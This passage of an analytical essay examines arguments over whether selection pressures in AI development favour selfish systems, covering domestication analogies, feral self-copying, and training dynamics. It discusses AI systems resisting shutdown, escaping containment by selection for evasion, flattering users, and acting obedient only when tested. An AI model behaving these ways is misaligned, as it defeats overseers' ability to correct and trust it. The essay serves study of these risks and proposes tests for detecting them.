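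Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. An AI has reason to return favours only while people have something to offer it. Kinship would lead AI systems to favour one another, since people are more closely related to cows than to any AI.

The point about kinship is only partly right. Selection favours helping those who are more likely than the average competitor to share the helper's disposition. If AI systems compete mainly with one another, an AI gains no more by helping a random AI than by helping a random person. Selection could therefore favour systems that help their own copies against everyone else, including other AIs, but that wouldn't unite AIs against people.

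### Adding human choice to the model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks reached an extreme conclusion without a model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. Cowen wanted a model that assumes people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. It would also assume that people can make contracts that reward an AI for good work, and can stop investing in an AI that shirks completely.

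A contract influences an agent only if the agent wants something people can give or withhold, so the second assumption fits a system that reasons about its choices better than one that acts on an inherited disposition. The first assumption applies to both kinds of system. Ely and Szentes's model of self-copying machines already includes buyers who choose among the machines.

A simpler calculation shows how human choice can change the outcome even when all of Lewontin's conditions hold. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes over one generation:

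change in average z = [Cov(*w*, z) + E(*w* · d)] / W

Here *z* is a system's trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *d* is the average difference between its copies' trait and its own. *W* is the average of *w*, and E stands for the average over all systems. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes made during copying. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies.

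Suppose half of all systems resist being switched off (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). The resisters leave 1.1 copies each and the others 0.9. The first term is 0.05, so selection alone would raise the resisters' share from 50% to 55%. But suppose developers also retrain a fifth of the resisters' copies not to resist. The second term is then −0.11, and the share falls to 44%. It keeps falling in later generations, because each resister now leaves only 0.88 resisting copies.

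A trait can disappear even if systems that have it leave more copies than others. To eliminate this trait, developers would have to find and correct more than about 18% of the resisting copies in every generation.

### Wolves and dogs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework by Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development differs from typical natural selection in at least four:

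| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Copying errors and recombination | Often planned by engineers |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Ideas borrowed from many systems |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a new design from scratch |
| What decides success | Conditions that nobody chose | Choices by developers and customers |

The last difference matters most for their argument. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, just as wolves do. But people killed dogs that attacked them, or stopped those dogs from breeding, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because GPT-4's developers decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models for the chance to copy itself. The developers had good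 reason to remove any sign of selfishness.

Hendrycks treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but point out that it greatly affects which traits selection produces. This seems right, so Lewontin's conditions can't establish the conclusion by themselves. But domesticated AI systems wouldn't necessarily be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

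Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever AI might work out what its breeders were looking for and hide its selfishness. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. They add that for hidden selfishness to evolve, it would have to increase over many generations without developers successfully selecting against it.

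The charge of circularity is less convincing, because selection always works on variants that arose for some other reason. An accident of training could produce a slightly selfish system, and selection could then favor it. The system wouldn't need to understand its situation, just as a moth doesn't understand its camouflage. A better question is whether developers would notice in time, which depends on them and their tests.

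Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be dangerous if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Selection could then favour selfishness, as it does in wild animals. Even so, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

### Breeders and ecosystems

A 2026 exchange in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, concerns how close AI is to that point. It began with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without anyone directing it.

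Breeders get more of what they measure, such as high scores on a coding test, along with any traits that happen to go with it. An ecosystem favours whatever leaves the most copies, which can lead to very different results. Müller and colleagues use the example of Tierra, in which the ecologist Tom Ray let small programs copy themselves inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only pressure was to copy quickly. The programs became shorter, since a short program takes less time to copy, and some began to use other programs' instructions to copy themselves.

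These parasites had lost an ability that they could get from a host, much as tapeworms lost their guts. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that parasites of the parasites followed, then immunity, and later cooperation between programs. So an ecosystem can produce cooperation as well as selfishness. But nobody had asked for any of these behaviours, and none of the programs could reason.

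Evolving AI could therefore be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, just as viruses are dangerous without being intelligent. Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about most of the risk, but agrees in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the debate has focused too narrowly on human-level intelligence.

AI might also evolve faster than Tierra's programs did. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its account of the paper, notes that AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve their own design, without waiting for helpful random errors. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages. Planned changes and borrowing are among the features that make AI development less Darwinian on Godfrey-Smith's scale. The scale measures how well the theory of natural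 selection describes a process, so a process can score low and still be dangerous.

In an ecosystem, attempts at control can also favour systems that escape it. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria alive, and argue that any containment that isn't completely effective will select for evasion. But this can only happen if a variant that is better at evading control appears before the population dies out. Suppose a population starts with 1,000 programs. Each day, every program makes one copy, and defenders then delete 60% of all programs. The population shrinks by a fifth each day and makes about 5,000 copies before it disappears. If one copy in 10,000 is a variant that defenders delete only 40% of the time, the chance that this variant appears is about 39%, and its numbers then tend to grow by a fifth each day. If defenders delete 90% of ordinary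 programs instead, the population makes only 1,250 copies, and the chance falls to about 12%.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a reply published in *PNAS*, Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eliminate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites is less reassuring if AI systems could eventually run without people, because they would not need us to survive as parasites need their hosts.

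### Who controls copying

The main disagreement in the exchange is whether today's AI has begun to move from breeding towards an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step in that direction. In this research system, a language model rewrites coding agents, and agents that do well on coding tests produce more versions. Boudry answers that people chose the tests, so this is still breeding. He seems right about this system, since its agents can leave copies only through those tests.

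The case is less clear for models whose weights are public, because anyone can copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues think that many users with different aims look more like an ecology than a farm. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may select for keeping users' attention, and criminals for the ability to cause harm. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan. People who want different things can be expected to breed different kinds of AI, as they have bred different kinds of dog. If they breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human aims, as it did when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive.

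But people can control every act of copying without controlling the result. In the example of the two agents, each firm deliberately copied whatever brought in the most profit, and lawbreaking still spread, though the firms might all have preferred a market without it. Boudry's point about diversity also holds only if people's aims really differ. A hospital and a bank use AI for different things, but both may prefer the cheaper system.

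Researchers could test this by following models that different groups have modified for different purposes over many versions. If the models diverge as sheepdogs and lapdogs did, the breeders' preferences are probably shaping them. If nearly all of them become harder to switch off, although nobody wanted that, some shared pressure is shaping them.

Copying without human involvement would be stronger evidence of an ecosystem. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but say it makes a move to an ecosystem possible.

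AI systems that can copy themselves form a self-sustaining population only if each unsupervised copy starts, on average, more than one other lasting copy before someone shuts it down. Natural selection also requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread. A population that kept growing and changing after people stopped starting or choosing copies would show that an ecosystem exists. If escaped copies always died out within a few generations, Boudry's description of AI as domesticated would still hold. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems needs measurable thresholds. They would look at the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

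### What selection acts on

Even if people lost control of some copying, what was being selected would still matter. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that biological evolution selects whole organisms, which have to survive long enough to reproduce, whereas machine learning selects the parts and methods that make up a system. Training adjusts a model's numerical weights, and researchers choose its architecture, training method and data. The criterion in each case is how well the model does its tasks, not whether it survives.

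Most training also works differently from natural selection. Suppose a model has a single weight, v, which starts at 0, and its error is (v − 3)². At that point, raising v reduces the error at a rate of 6 per unit. A training step that changes v by a tenth of that rate moves it to 0.6, which reduces the error from 9 to 5.76. The next step starts from 0.6. Natural selection would need a population of models with different values of v, in which the models with the largest errors left fewer copies. Either process could reduce the error, but this kind of training doesn't need competing systems that try to stay alive.

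Drexler concludes that intelligence doesn't come with a drive for self-preservation by default. Many AI products are temporary combinations of models, with no lasting individual to preserve. The usual argument for convergent drives assumes that a system acts on final goals of its own, while current models mostly respond to requests. Like Boudry and Friederich, Drexler compares them to domestic animals.

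The essay's title is stronger than its argument. Drexler accepts that learning from human writing, developers' training choices, or economic pressure can lead systems to behave as if they wanted to survive. He calls these contingent risks, which people can reduce by building and training systems differently. He is more worried that selection for pleasing people will succeed too well, as when social media feeds hold people's attention in ways that harm them.

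Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, uses Drexler's distinction to argue that current models don't really deceive. A moth's false eyespots help spread the genes that produce them, but Boudry argues that fooling people doesn't affect whether a deployed model is copied in future. This goes too far, because if users give high ratings to flattering falsehoods and developers train the next version on those ratings, successful falsehoods affect what that version is like. Hendrycks describes the same pressure on systems that only appear useful. This pressure favours pleasing people, but doesn't by itself favour dominating them.

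The missing pressure for survival may also be less important than Drexler suggests. Selection depends on whose success affects the next generation, and it doesn't require individuals to last. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of one model, and one avoids shutdown for a year. If developers build the next version without using anything from it, its survival makes no difference. But if they train the next version on records of what all the instances did, an instance that ran ten times as long could contribute ten times as much data. Whatever kept it running would then be more common in the training data.

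Researchers could check this by measuring whether longer-lasting instances have more influence on later versions. They could ask the same about prompts, models and companies, since selection may act on several of these at once. A person and an AI could also form a single unit of selection. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines parents copying their AI's algorithms to their children's devices. If some of these AIs affected how many children people had, selection would act on the pair, and an AI that helped its owner raise a family could spread without copying itself.

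### Breeding for a trait or for its appearance

Breeders can select only for what they can detect. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, which could hide rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years and produced docile dogs without knowing anything about genetics.

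A long experiment with foxes supports him. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding the foxes least afraid of people and least aggressive towards them. Within about six generations, some foxes sought human attention and licked people's hands. The breeders judged only outward behaviour, but the foxes they bred were tame outside the tests too.

Müller and colleagues think livestock are a poor comparison because people bred animals for traits such as fur and milk, which made them no harder to control, whereas they will breed AI for intelligence, which reduces the advantage that lets people control it. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any person and have not become disobedient. Neither comparison is very close. People have also bred animals to be easier to control, as the foxes and many dogs show. But a chess program can only choose moves, so greater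 skill gives it no new way to resist its owner. An agent that can write software and manage accounts may gain such ways as it improves, whether or not it has any motive to use them.

Rare failures are a problem even if an AI never hides anything. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. That still allows up to 3,000 failures a day if the system does a million tasks daily. Passing more tests would lower that limit, but only if the tests resemble the situations in which people use the system.

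The problem is worse if a system behaves differently when people are watching. Suppose one system is always obedient and another is obedient only during tests. Both pass every test, so developers who rely on the tests have no reason to prefer the first. If the second does slightly better at its work, they will copy it more often. A fox could hardly have acted tame only during Belyaev's tests, because it had no way of knowing what he wanted.

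To find out which trait they had bred, developers could compare a system's behaviour in their usual tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, when it had no sign that anyone was checking. They could also keep some tests out of the selection process. If each generation did as well on those as on the usual tests, the comparison with dogs and foxes would look sound. If the gap between the two sets of results grew with each generation, developers would be breeding systems that were good at passing the usual tests.
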